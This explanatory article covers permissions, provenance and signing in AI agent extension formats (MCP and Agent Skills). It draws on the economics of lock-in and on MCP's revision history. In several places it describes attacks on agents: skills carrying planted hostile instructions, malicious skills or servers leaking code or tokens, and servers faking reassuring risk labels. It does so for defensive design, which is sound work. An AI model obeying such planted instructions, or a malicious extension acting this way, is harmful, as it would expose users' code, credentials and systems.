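# Permissions, provenance and signing in agent extension formats: what early conventions fix and what can be added later

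## What is an agent capability format, and which safety properties could it carry?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running programs, querying a database or sending a message. Much of what an agent can do comes from extensions that outsiders write and users install. An agent capability format is an agreed file layout or protocol that developers use to describe what their extensions offer. The main examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside programs, and Agent Skills, which packages instructions as folders. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, hosts both. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers have published 1 million skills since the company launched the feature in October 2025, skills have been installed nearly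 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms have adopted the format.

### How an extension reaches an agent

An MCP extension is a server, a program on the user's own machine or elsewhere that offers the agent a set of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes how the agent uses them. The agent application requests the list of tools, and the model reads the descriptions and picks one. The application then sends the server the call with its arguments (for example, `get_weather` with "New York"). The server runs its own code and returns the result, which the application passes to the model.

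A skill is a folder, with no server. It contains a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header that names and describes the skill and a body that explains in prose how to do some job. The folder may also hold scripts. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, agents load the name and description at startup (about 100 tokens, or word fragments, per skill), the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and the scripts and reference files only when needed. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine, because a tool performs one operation, while a skill strings many together and includes some account of when to start and stop.

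People usually find extensions through a registry, which is a service or list they can search and install from. MCP has an official registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) announced as an open catalogue of "self-reported information" from server maintainers. It stores descriptions of servers and, according to Model Context Protocol documentation, uses internet domain records to verify the names under which publishers list them. Skills also have marketplaces, but users can install a skill without one by copying its folder to the place where the agent looks for it.

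The host is the agent application that loads the extension and acts on the user's behalf. (MCP's maintainers often call it the "client", though strictly the client is the component inside the host that talks to a server.) The host usually lets the model choose which extension to use. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement for skills, in which the host puts the names, descriptions and file paths of the installed skills into the model's context and the model decides whether to use one.

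*An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, a post by grith, a company that makes a security proxy for coding agents, describes a developer who inspects and installs a skill on Monday. The model first activates it on Thursday, during a task that looks unrelated. Information about the skill would have been most useful to the developer on Monday, when the main evidence was the contents of its folder and listing.

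### Three questions about one skill

Skills that write release notes, the summary of changes that accompanies a new version of a program, are common. The *Release Notes Generator* from skills.sh has the agent read the project's version history in git and then query GitHub for the changes the team has merged. Zapier's *Release Changelog Generator* does similar work, then writes a file and runs a command that updates the company's news pages. This work uses files, programs, the network and a login.

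An agent capability format could carry three safety properties that a user might want to check before installing an extension. Permissions state what the extension would be allowed to do, provenance records who made it and from what, and a signature makes it possible to detect whether anyone has altered it in transit.

A *declared permission* answers the first question. It is a request in the extension's manifest for permission to do something. The *manifest* is the machine-readable part of an extension that describes the extension to the software that loads it. In a skill, the manifest is the header of SKILL.md.

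*Provenance* is verifiable information about who made an extension and from what source. The working definition in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification) covers "where, when and how something was produced".

A *signature* answers the third. It is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved the skill's exact bytes. If someone changes one character after signing, the signature check fails.

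A full manifest for the release-notes skill might look like this. The syntax is illustrative and is not part of Agent Skills or MCP. The permissions part follows a sketch by grith.

```yaml
# ILLUSTRATIVE SYNTAX ONLY
name: release-notes
version: 2.1.0
permissions:
  files:
    read:  [".git/**", "package.json"]
    write: ["CHANGELOG.md"]
  programs: ["git", "gh", "python3"]
  network:  ["api.github.com:443"]
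  secrets:  ["GITHUB_TOKEN"]
provenance:
  source:  "example-org/release-notes"
  commit:  "9f2c41e"
  record:  "release-notes.provenance"
signature:
  key:     "example-org-release-key"
  file:    "release-notes.sig"
```

To enforce the file lines, a host would let the skill read the project's git history and one configuration file, let it write to the changelog, and block all other file access. If a bundled script tried to read the developer's private login keys, the read would fail. An on-screen warning would not be enough, because the script would already have the keys by the time anyone read it.

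The programs line lets the host start git, GitHub's command-line program `gh` and the Python interpreter. It is the weakest line of the set because Python can do nearly anything a program can do, and git can send a repository's contents to any server. The line therefore restricts little unless the file and network limits also cover every process these programs start. According to grith, a manifest is useful only if those processes inherit the limits.

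To enforce the network line, the host would allow connections to GitHub's API and block all others. The secrets line gives a credential's name but never its value. The host would look up the GitHub token, supply it to the skill's programs and withhold every other credential on the machine. These two lines also let a reader tell apart skills that sound alike. Playbooks' *Changelog Generator* is described much like any other changelog skill, but its setup steps require a GitHub login and an API key for Google's Gemini model, which it uses for summaries. A manifest of this kind would list Gemini as a second host and its key as a second secret, and a company that keeps its commit history private would want to see both entries.

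These lines only request permissions, and the host compares each request with what the user or the employer permits. In the scheme that Pan and colleagues propose, each entry has one of three outcomes: allow, deny, or confirm with the user. A cautious host might let the skill read the git history, ask the user before the skill overwrites the changelog, and deny network access, in which case the notes would have to come from the local history alone. Even if the host grants every request, a malicious version of the skill could leak private code by posting it to GitHub with the same token and connection that the manifest requests.

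The provenance lines point to a record that the host would fetch and check. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the record for a JavaScript package includes the build environment, the exact source commit, the build instructions, and a link to an entry in a public log. A skill is mostly text, so its "build" may only copy files from a repository, and the link to a commit that others can read matters most. The host would confirm that the record describes the skill's files and that the source is the one the user expected.

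To verify the signature, the host would compute a digest of the files and check it against `release-notes.sig`, which is outside the signed material because a signature cannot cover itself. Anyone who can rewrite the folder can also replace the `key` line and sign with their own key, so the check is useful only if the host has obtained example-org's key from elsewhere, perhaps from a registry or an earlier version.

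### Why one property does not stand in for another

Permissions, provenance and signing are separate properties, not successive levels of safety. If an attacker copies a skill's permissions block into a folder with a different script, the declaration is unchanged but the signature check fails. An honest author can also sign a skill that declares no permissions.

SLSA's specification lists several real cases from older software. With The Great Suspender, a browser extension, an attacker published software that did not come from its purported source code. A signature from whoever controlled publication would still have verified, but provenance would have exposed the mismatch. SpySheriff was an anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. Accurate provenance would have traced it to its makers, and SLSA's scope excludes producers who intend harm.

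On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a legitimate software project. As SLSA (2026) explains, they ran their own code inside the project's release pipeline and took its signing credential from the machine's memory. The packages therefore carried valid signatures and provenance that correctly named the repository and workflow, so a user who checked both would have seen both checks pass. SLSA's stricter isolation requirements would have blocked this route, but the build system did not meet them. A signature proves that someone had the use of a key, and provenance records which pipeline ran, but neither describes what the code will do on the user's machine.

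A declared permission comes closer to answering that question, but it is only a statement by the author. It restricts the extension only if there is *enforcement*, meaning software outside the extension that blocks what the host has not granted. Without enforcement, the permissions block above is a *hint*, a declaration that can inform a decision but that nothing enforces. For example, MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but in a post on these labels the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) say that a server can claim the label and still delete the user's files. If a host has other grounds to trust the server, the label can still spare the user a confirmation prompt. The maintainers add that a guarantee has to come from network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach).

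Whether a declaration takes effect can depend on which product loads it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code checks the list of tools in a skill's header when authorising their use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read the list.

Declarations also seem to become inaccurate when nothing enforces them. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, 770 listed any tools, and 457 of those (59%) listed less than the folder's contents could do. Researchers who studied Android apps and browser extensions had found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An app on those platforms could not use a permission it had not requested,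 so an omission broke the app, whereas a skill still works when its header omits something. This explanation is persuasive, but the 59% should be read with caution because a language model inferred what each folder could do by reading it, and the Agent Skills specification never asked for a complete list.

Enforcement is also a matter of degree. Pan and colleagues built a system that pairs a manifest with a host-side check and refuses anything unauthorised. They tested it on skills containing planted hostile instructions. The system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 35.3% to 20.7% when the planted text blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was obvious.

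### Required, optional or absent

A format's designers can require a property, make it optional, or leave no place for it. Agent Skills has examples of each. A skill must have a name and a description. It can also include a list of pre-approved tools, which the specification marks as experimental. The format has no field for file paths, network hosts, secrets or signatures.

If the format required the network line, a host could reject a release-notes skill without one as malformed, just as it might reject a skill with no name. An author whose skill needs no network access would have to say so with an empty list. As long as hosts rejected skills that lacked the line, they would always have one to enforce, although the requirement would not guarantee that the line was true.

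If a format makes the line declaring network access optional, a missing line is ambiguous. The skill may never use the network, or its author may not have bothered to fill the line in. The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) chose to treat a tool with no labels as one that may destroy data and may reach the outside world. This is a sensible default, but MCP's maintainers concede that many servers ship without labels and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply it. A host that applied it strictly would constantly interrupt its users over harmless tools.

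Where the format has no field for the property, an author can still record it elsewhere. Agent Skills has an optional free-text field for requirements, and one of the specification's examples reads "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". A person can understand this, but a host cannot turn it into a rule about which addresses to block. Both formats also accept custom metadata, so an author could add a precise list of network addresses under a private name, but hosts written to the standard would ignore it because the standard doesn't define what it means.

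The difference between optional and required is larger for signatures than for the other two properties. Suppose example-org signs its release-notes skill and most other authors do not sign theirs. An attacker who alters the skill can delete the signature file and the lines that mention it instead of forging a new signature. The altered skill then looks like any other unsigned skill, and a host that accepts unsigned skills will load it.

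## Why do early choices in a format become hard to change?

A host could defeat an attacker who deletes a skill's signature by refusing to load unsigned skills, but almost every skill its users had installed would then stop working. Those skills, the hosts that load them and the people who use them make up the format's *installed base*. Adding a safety property to a format that already has an installed base is a *retrofit*. Retrofits are hard partly for economic reasons and partly because of how software reads files it can't fully interpret.

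### Network effects and the installed base

An agent format becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. Extension authors prefer a format that many hosts load, and companies that build hosts prefer a format with many extensions. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that when technologies improve with adoption, early accidents can determine which one the market settles on, even if it isn't the best.

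Puffert's survey of this literature, *Path Dependence*, gives a small numerical example of the model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time, and on average half of them prefer each. With no earlier adoptions, people get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each technology's payoff then rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its payoff is higher even for people who prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on. Until then, the lead rises and falls according to who happens to arrive next. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), a forerunner of the later article, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers. Once the lead reaches either barrier, the technology that is behind gets no more adopters.

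A and B are equally good in that version. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes and the technology that starts out worse ends up better. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The two are equal at 30 adoptions each, and at 90 each, B is worth 31 and A only 19. But the first person picks A, because 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after that. After 90 people have adopted A, a newcomer compares 19 with the 4 that B still offers, so the gap that a subsidy would have to close has widened from 6 to 15. B could be compared to a format that requires a permissions block, which is more work for the first authors but could be worth more later, when companies want to install extensions without inspecting each one by hand.

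Adding a block to an existing format is a somewhat different problem from choosing between two new formats. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) comes closer to addressing it. It shows that if users have to move to a new standard gradually, those who move early bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", in which people stay with the old standard although a move would be better overall. The first host to require permissions would bear this kind of burden, because it would have very few skills to offer.

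The same model can produce "excess momentum", in which a change goes ahead too readily and strands people who depend on the old standard. In agent formats, this might happen to people who rely on a skill its author no longer maintains. Farrell and Saloner also found that announcing a product in advance can be critical to its success. MCP's deprecation policy is one way for a format's maintainers to give advance notice of changes.

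A standard can outlast all the equipment that first used it, as the standard railway gauge has. Puffert traces this gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the early gauge-specific equipment is still in use, but the gauge lasted because railways replaced worn-out wheels to fit the existing track and worn-out track to fit the existing wheels. Hosts and extensions depend on each other similarly, although a software update costs far less than new track.

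### Developers first, security later

Network effects may also explain why designers leave security out at first. Anderson made this argument about operating systems in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In a market that tends towards one winner, a vendor has to enter quickly and appeal to application developers even more than to users. Mandatory security makes the developers' work harder, so in Anderson's phrase it "would subtract value". Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privilege or its equivalent, which often made the controls irrelevant. Anderson thought that shipping early and fixing later was rational in many such markets.

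The argument applies fairly well to skills. A person can write a minimal SKILL.md file in a few minutes. If the format had required a list of file paths and network addresses from the start, fewer people might have written skills, and a rival format without that requirement might have become more widely used. This is a conjecture about incentives, and the designers may have left the list out just because they had other things to build first.

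Restrictions become harder to add the longer a platform waits. By the time it has many users to protect, developers have written programs that assume free access, and a new restriction will break some of them. The extra work then falls on the developers whose goodwill the vendor wanted at the start.

### Why old software ignores a new safety field

Suppose the maintainers of Agent Skills add an official permissions block to the SKILL.md header. A host written before the change reads the fields it knows and skips the rest. Programmers often write parsers (the code that turns a file into data a program can use) this way so that newer files still work in older software.

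An old host can ignore most new fields without harm. If it ignores the field for a skill's icon, the user sees no icon. But ignoring a restriction removes it. An author may declare that a skill can connect only to GitHub's API, and an old host will load the skill and let it connect anywhere, without warning, because the host's code predates the field. Such a host *fails open*, meaning that it allows an action when a declaration is missing or unrecognized. A host that *fails closed* would refuse the action.

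X.509, the standard format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, has a way to handle extensions that older software does not recognise. Each extension to a certificate consists of an identifier, a value and a true-or-false flag called *critical*. Software that does not recognise an extension may ignore it if the flag is false, but must reject the certificate if the flag is true. For example, a company might hold a certificate that lets it issue further certificates, but only for names under its own domain. If the extension that sets this limit is critical, a browser too old to understand it will reject the company's certificates. Otherwise, the old browser could ignore the limit and accept certificates issued by the company for any website.

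A critical flag works only if the first generation of software already enforces it. If the maintainers of Agent Skills added one today, existing hosts would ignore both the flag and the field it marked. The maintainers would have to change something that old hosts already check. For instance, they could move the instructions from SKILL.md to a file with a new name, so that old hosts would find no skill to load. This amounts to starting a second format. The flag also needs a signature to protect it from tampering. In a certificate, the issuer's signature covers the flag, so nobody can switch it off unnoticed, but anyone who can rewrite an unsigned skill can delete both the flag and the restriction.

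The room designers leave for later additions may turn out to be unusable. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 8170, describes extension points that have "rusted" because nobody used them. For example, many programs ignored or misread the major version number in HTTP, the web's main protocol, and only a limited range of values still worked. Some engineers now try to prevent this by making extension points appear to be in use before anyone needs them, a practice known as greasing.

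Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), standardized in 2001, lets routers signal that a link is becoming congested without dropping data. When computers began to set the new flags, some home routers crashed and firewalls started stripping the flags or discarding the traffic, so deployment stalled. According to Thaler, deployment recovered after Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN whenever a client requested it, without requesting it themselves. This was a low-risk first step because it broke nothing for clients that did not request ECN. Support among the top million web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

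### How much protection partial adoption gives

A permission protects a user only if the extension's author has declared it and the host enforces it. Let *p* be the share of installs whose extension declares permissions, and let *q* be the share of installs on hosts that enforce them. If the two are independent, the protected share of installs is *pq*. If the enforcing hosts fail closed, they refuse extensions that declare nothing, and a share *q*(1 − *p*) of installs breaks.

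With invented figures of *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, 15% of installs are protected and 35% break. The other 50% go through hosts that do not enforce anything, so they work as before but are unprotected. If the enforcing hosts fail open instead, no install breaks for lack of a declaration, but 85% are unprotected. The table gives other invented combinations.

| Extensions that declare (*p*) | Installs through enforcing hosts (*q*) | Protected | Broken if hosts fail closed | Unprotected if hosts fail open |
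|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 4.75% | 99.75% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 35% | 85% |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 63% | 73% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% | 19% |

Raising *q* alone from 50% to 90% protects another 12% of installs but breaks another 28%. Raising *p* alone from 30% to 90% protects another 30% and reduces breakage to 5%. Getting authors to declare before hosts begin to refuse therefore breaks far fewer installs, but authors have little reason to go first, because a declaration takes some work and protects almost nobody while *q* is near zero.

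Companies that build hosts have their own reason to wait. If a company considers a broken install as bad as a protected install is good, refusing undeclared extensions is worthwhile only when *p* is above one half. If a broken install is three times as bad, perhaps because the user moves to a competitor's host, *p* has to exceed three quarters. Agent Skills is far below both thresholds on the one field that resembles a permission. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues examined, about 87% of the skills with a readable header listed no tools, so a host that required the list would have refused them.

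Failing open avoids the breakage but discourages authors from declaring permissions. If an author declares permissions but forgets one, the skill will fail on an enforcing host. A skill with no declaration will still run, so a malicious author will declare nothing.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If authors who declare permissions mostly write for hosts that enforce them, declared skills will be installed through enforcing hosts more often than chance would predict. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, as many as 30% of installs could be protected, and only 20% would break. If no declared skills were installed through enforcing hosts, no installs would be protected and all 50% that go through those hosts would break. The formula also assumes every declaration is accurate, but strict enforcement would break some skills with incomplete declarations.

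People may hold back even more than these incentives imply. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) reports a laboratory test of Farrell and Saloner's model, in which players decide whether to move irreversibly to a new platform. Players readily followed others, much as the model predicted, but they also showed a "reluctance to lead" that it did not account for.

### What internet engineers learned from earlier protocols

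Protocols have succeeded despite launching with weak security. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) concluded from eight case studies that the most important factors at the start were meeting a real need and being useful to early adopters before everyone else had joined. Security vulnerabilities did not seem to limit initial success, since attackers often take an interest only once a protocol has enough users to be worth attacking. The early web had no way to keep credit card numbers confidential, and its basic login method sent passwords in clear text. The first version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, was vulnerable to an attacker between the two machines.

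Thaler and Aboba write that a protocol can survive security flaws if it is extensible enough for later versions to fix them, but that flaws combined with limited extensibility tend "to be deadly". Their example is some early online multiplayer games that were popular at first but failed because they could not keep cheats out. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, was an intermediate case. It was not extensible, but the wider Wi-Fi standard was, so engineers could develop replacements.

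This is encouraging for MCP and Agent Skills, since both accept extra fields, though eight cases cannot show how often such repairs succeed. Old hosts may also ignore a new field even if the format accepts it. Thaler and Aboba found that change comes most easily when the people who must do the work are also those who benefit most. Someone who replaces WEP on their own wireless network protects that network, but a skill author who writes a permissions block mainly protects other people.

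Thaler discusses how to carry out such a change. One way is a "flag day", when everyone switches at once, but this is impractical when many parties are involved, as they already are with Agent Skills. Alternatively, the old and new versions can coexist for a time, but the longer they overlap, the more the old version may spread. Attackers can also choose the weaker version, or force its use by pretending not to understand the stronger one. With skills, they would only need to leave out the permissions block.

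Incompatible changes are easier to make early, while few people rely on a format. When the internet's standards body revised its rules for domain names in non-Latin scripts, it accepted a few incompatibilities with the old rules, partly because few such names were in use yet. The move to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, was much harder and was still in progress 21 years after the specification appeared. For much of that time, internet providers and websites gained little by adopting it, because everyone they wanted to reach already had the old system. Some governments offered tax incentives or mandated support, but few of these measures had much effect.

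Coordinated events seem to have helped more. On World IPv6 Day, and again at World IPv6 Launch, large competitors turned on IPv6 together, so none of them had to fear being the only one to lose customers if something broke. Thaler credits much of the success to the Internet Society, the non-profit that brought the companies together. Host companies could similarly agree on a date after which none of them would load a newly published skill without a permissions block. Older skills would continue to work until *p* passed an agreed level. This follows Thaler's advice to tie each phase of a transition to a stated criterion. Applying the rule first to authors who are still active would also keep *q*(1 − *p*) small.

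### Is lock-in rarer than economists have claimed?

Some economists doubt that markets get stuck with bad standards as often as this suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that QWERTY won because early typing schools taught it, and that its lead then kept out the better Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that Dvorak was better.

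Much of the case for the Dvorak keyboard rested on a wartime US Navy study. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the study's flaws. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while eighteen who trained further on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

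Their broader argument, as Puffert summarises it, is that people can look ahead and coordinate. Arthur's model excludes this by assumption, because its adopters cannot wait and nobody owns or promotes either technology. In reality, the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. If nobody finds a way to profit from a switch, it may cost more than it is worth, and keeping the existing technology is then efficient. On this view, a format lacks permissions either because nobody has yet acted on a profitable opportunity to add them or because they would cost more than they are worth.

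The laboratory evidence is mixed. HKUST (2010) describes an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which 80 people, in groups of four, repeatedly chose between a better and a worse platform. The worse platform usually had a monopoly for the first third of the time. No group got stuck on it in sixty rounds of competition, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2014) replicated the result in *Platform selection in the lab*, but coordination failed when they raised some payoffs that players would receive only away from equilibrium, without changing anyone's best response to the others. Four people choosing a platform for their own benefit are also in a very different situation from thousands of authors doing unpaid work to protect strangers.

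British coal wagons are a closer parallel. Puffert cites estimates that replacing the country's small, antiquated wagons with larger ones owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of them had been replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Puffert thinks this was a market failure, but concedes it may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because nobody has worked out whether the gains would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules.

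A retrofit can go wrong through fragmentation as well as lock-in. Weyl and White argue in *Let the Right “One” Win* that platforms often delay taking revenue to draw users together, which makes inefficient lock-in much less likely but fragmentation a greater danger. For agent formats, fragmentation could mean several hosts with incompatible permission syntaxes and many authors who support none of them.

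The strongest evidence against Liebowitz and Margolis would be a safety property that people failed to add later even though its benefits clearly outweighed the effort. Android is a favourable case for their view, because Google owns the platform and could push developers forward by requiring new apps to target recent versions of Android. Package signing is a harder test, since registries, authors and the people who install packages can each wait for the others to act. If signing spread once tools made it easy, the effort involved was probably the main obstacle, and leaving packages unsigned had been a reasonable choice. If signing stayed rare even where it was easy and its benefits were clear, a failure to coordinate would be a better explanation.

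## Which safety properties does the Model Context Protocol specify, and when were they added?

MCP's maintainers have published five dated revisions of the specification. The launch version of November 2024 had no rules on authorization, meaning who may use a server and for what. In March 2025 the maintainers added optional authorization rules, as well as labels that describe how risky a tool is. They have tightened the rules in every revision since but left the labels almost unchanged. No revision specifies a signature, digest or version number for a tool's definition.

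| Revision | Authorization | What a tool definition contains | How a server identifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None | Name, description, input schema | A name it chooses |
| 2025-03-26 | Optional, using OAuth 2.1 | Adds optional risk labels | No change |
| 2025-06-18 | Optional; each token works at one server | Adds a display title and an output schema | No change |
| 2025-11-25 | Optional; users can grant access in stages | Adds icons | Adds an optional description |
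| 2026-07-28 | Optional; hosts check who issued an authorization | Allows more complex schemas | A name it chooses, which may not be unique |

### The launch version

At launch, Model Context Protocol (2024) defined a tool by its name, description and input schema. Specifications of this kind use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that developers can set aside for a good reason. Most of the safeguards for users were recommendations to hosts. The protocol recommended that a person be able to deny a tool call, and that the host ask for confirmation and show the inputs before sending them, so that the user could notice if they included private data. A host could therefore claim to conform without ever asking for confirmation. The protocol did require servers to take some precautions, such as validating inputs and controlling access.

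On authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left hosts and servers to negotiate their own arrangements while the maintainers considered what to add.

The launch version included a feature called Roots, through which a host gives a server a list of directories to work in. The list is advisory, unlike a file permission. A local server is an ordinary program with the user's own access to files, so it can read other directories unless a sandbox stops it.

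### What the authorization rules protect

In March 2025, the maintainers added an authorization framework that uses OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues a token that the program sends with each request.

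*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) illustrates the current version of this process with an assistant fetching a board presentation from a company's file store. The assistant first sends a request without a token. The file store rejects it and returns the address of a document that identifies the authorization server it trusts. The assistant sends the user to that server to sign in and approve access, collects a token, and tries again. The token's scope limits what the assistant can do, for example to reading one collection of files. If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the store rejects the request and specifies the extra scope required, and the assistant has to request a new token.

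A scope is an enforced permission, but it limits only what the agent can do at the server, not what the server can do with the agent's data or, if it runs locally, with the user's machine. A server that writes release notes could require a properly scoped token and still copy every commit message it receives to an address unknown to the user. MCP has no field for declaring that address. Scopes also depend on consent that the user gives once. Dissanayaka points out that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user didn't foresee.

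Authorization has been optional in every revision, including the latest, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The authorization rules do not cover servers that use stdio, in which the host runs the server as a local program and exchanges text with it directly. These servers should instead take their credentials from the environment, usually a key the user has stored in a setting on the machine.

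According to Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services, 88% of MCP servers require credentials but only 8.5% use modern OAuth. Most of the others rely on long-lived static secrets. Under the specification, stdio servers are not supposed to use the OAuth rules, which explains some of this gap.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) sent anonymous requests for a tool list to 9,234 remote servers listed in a July 2026 snapshot of the official registry. About half returned tools, and none of the servers that responded refused with the standard errors for missing authorization. A server can publish its tool list and still require a token for each call, so anonymous clients could not necessarily use the tools.

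### How the maintainers tightened the rules

The March 2025 version already required hosts to use PKCE, a one-time secret that stops someone who intercepts a login code from exchanging it for a token. But that version didn't tie a token to one server. If two servers trusted the same authorization server, a malicious one could present the token it received from a host to the other, which might accept it. In June 2025 the maintainers began to require hosts to name the server they want a token for, a change that Model Context Protocol (2025) explains as a defence against malicious servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) also says that a server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not forward the tokens it receives.

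The November 2025 revision let users grant access in stages, so an agent could begin with a narrow scope. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), under the revision hosts should also obtain explicit consent before installing or running a local server. A list of permissions would be most useful at that point, but the revision didn't add one.

In July 2026 the maintainers addressed a different attack. A host may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious server can try to trick it into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate one. To prevent this, the authorization server includes its own identifier in the response so that the host can compare it with the one it expected. Many existing authorization servers don't send this identifier, so hosts that required it would break logins through those servers.

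Under the new rule, the host must check the identifier if it is present. If it is missing, the host must reject the response if the authorization server has advertised in its published settings that it sends one; otherwise, the host proceeds. Older authorization servers therefore continue to work, but without the protection. The maintainers expect a later revision to make the identifier mandatory.

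This works better than an optional signature inside a skill folder, which an attacker can delete without leaving a trace. Here the host separately fetches the promise to include an identifier before the login begins, so it can notice if the identifier is missing. A registry could offer similar protection for signatures by recording which authors always sign, provided hosts obtained that record over a channel the attacker did not control.

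### What the maintainers chose to break

Two of the features that the July 2026 revision deprecates concern permissions and identity. One is Dynamic Client Registration, in which a host sends an authorization server a description of itself and receives an identifier. Model Context Protocol (2025) strongly recommended it in March 2025 because hosts cannot know every server in advance. But each authorization server had to keep a record of every host that registered, including many that would never return.

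The replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the host that the authorization server fetches from a web address. That address also serves as the host's identifier. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes this as a shift from a registration record to control of a domain. The maintainers deprecated the old method 16 months after strongly recommending it, and authorization servers that have not switched can still use it.

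Servers have no equivalent way to prove who they are to users. A remote server's web certificate ties the connection to its domain, but the server can report any name. The Model Context Protocol's rules on tools include a warning to hosts that two servers may report the same name. A local server has whatever identity the user attached to the package when installing it.

The other deprecated feature is Roots. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* suggests passing directories as tool inputs or setting them in the server's configuration instead. Users lose little protection, because servers could always ignore the list of directories. But Roots was the closest thing MCP had to a file permission, and the maintainers are retiring it rather than asking hosts to enforce it.

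Neither feature can be removed before July 2027, because the revision introduced a policy requiring at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. According to the maintainers' announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog, removing Roots will also take a separate proposal. Features can stay in the specification for more than a year after they are replaced. The maintainers replaced an old method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, and it was still in the specification, marked as deprecated, in July 2026. If the maintainers ever required signed tool definitions, developers of unsigned ones would presumably get a similar period of notice.

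Yet the same revision broke compatibility elsewhere by removing the opening handshake and the sessions that tied a host to one copy of a server. Developers had ten weeks to test their software against the locked release candidate before the final version came out. Descope classifies the changes to how hosts and servers communicate as breaking, but none of the six authorization proposals.

The maintainers broke compatibility to make remote servers easier to run. Operators no longer need special routing or a shared session store, so many of the people who had to rewrite code also benefited. This fits Thaler and Aboba's finding that change comes most easily when the people who have to make it also benefit from it. The maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, so a mandatory safety field was probably easier to add in July 2026 than it will be in any later revision.

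### What is an untrusted label worth?

The risk labels, which MCP calls tool annotations, are four optional true-or-false fields in a tool definition. The specification sets a default value for each.

| Label | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
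| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check its output for hostile content if true |

While reviewing the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, thought hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a harmless one such as a display title. Under the compromise described in the maintainers' March 2026 post on the MCP blog, every annotation is a hint, hosts must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and each host decides which servers to trust.

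The defaults make the objection stronger. A host can safely believe an unknown server's warning that a tool is destructive, because a false warning only adds an extra prompt. But a host that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so the warning changes nothing. Only the reassuring values can change what such a host does, and a malicious server would fake those.

The maintainers write that most hosts trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinction. If a user installs a server by mistake, these hosts also trust its labels.

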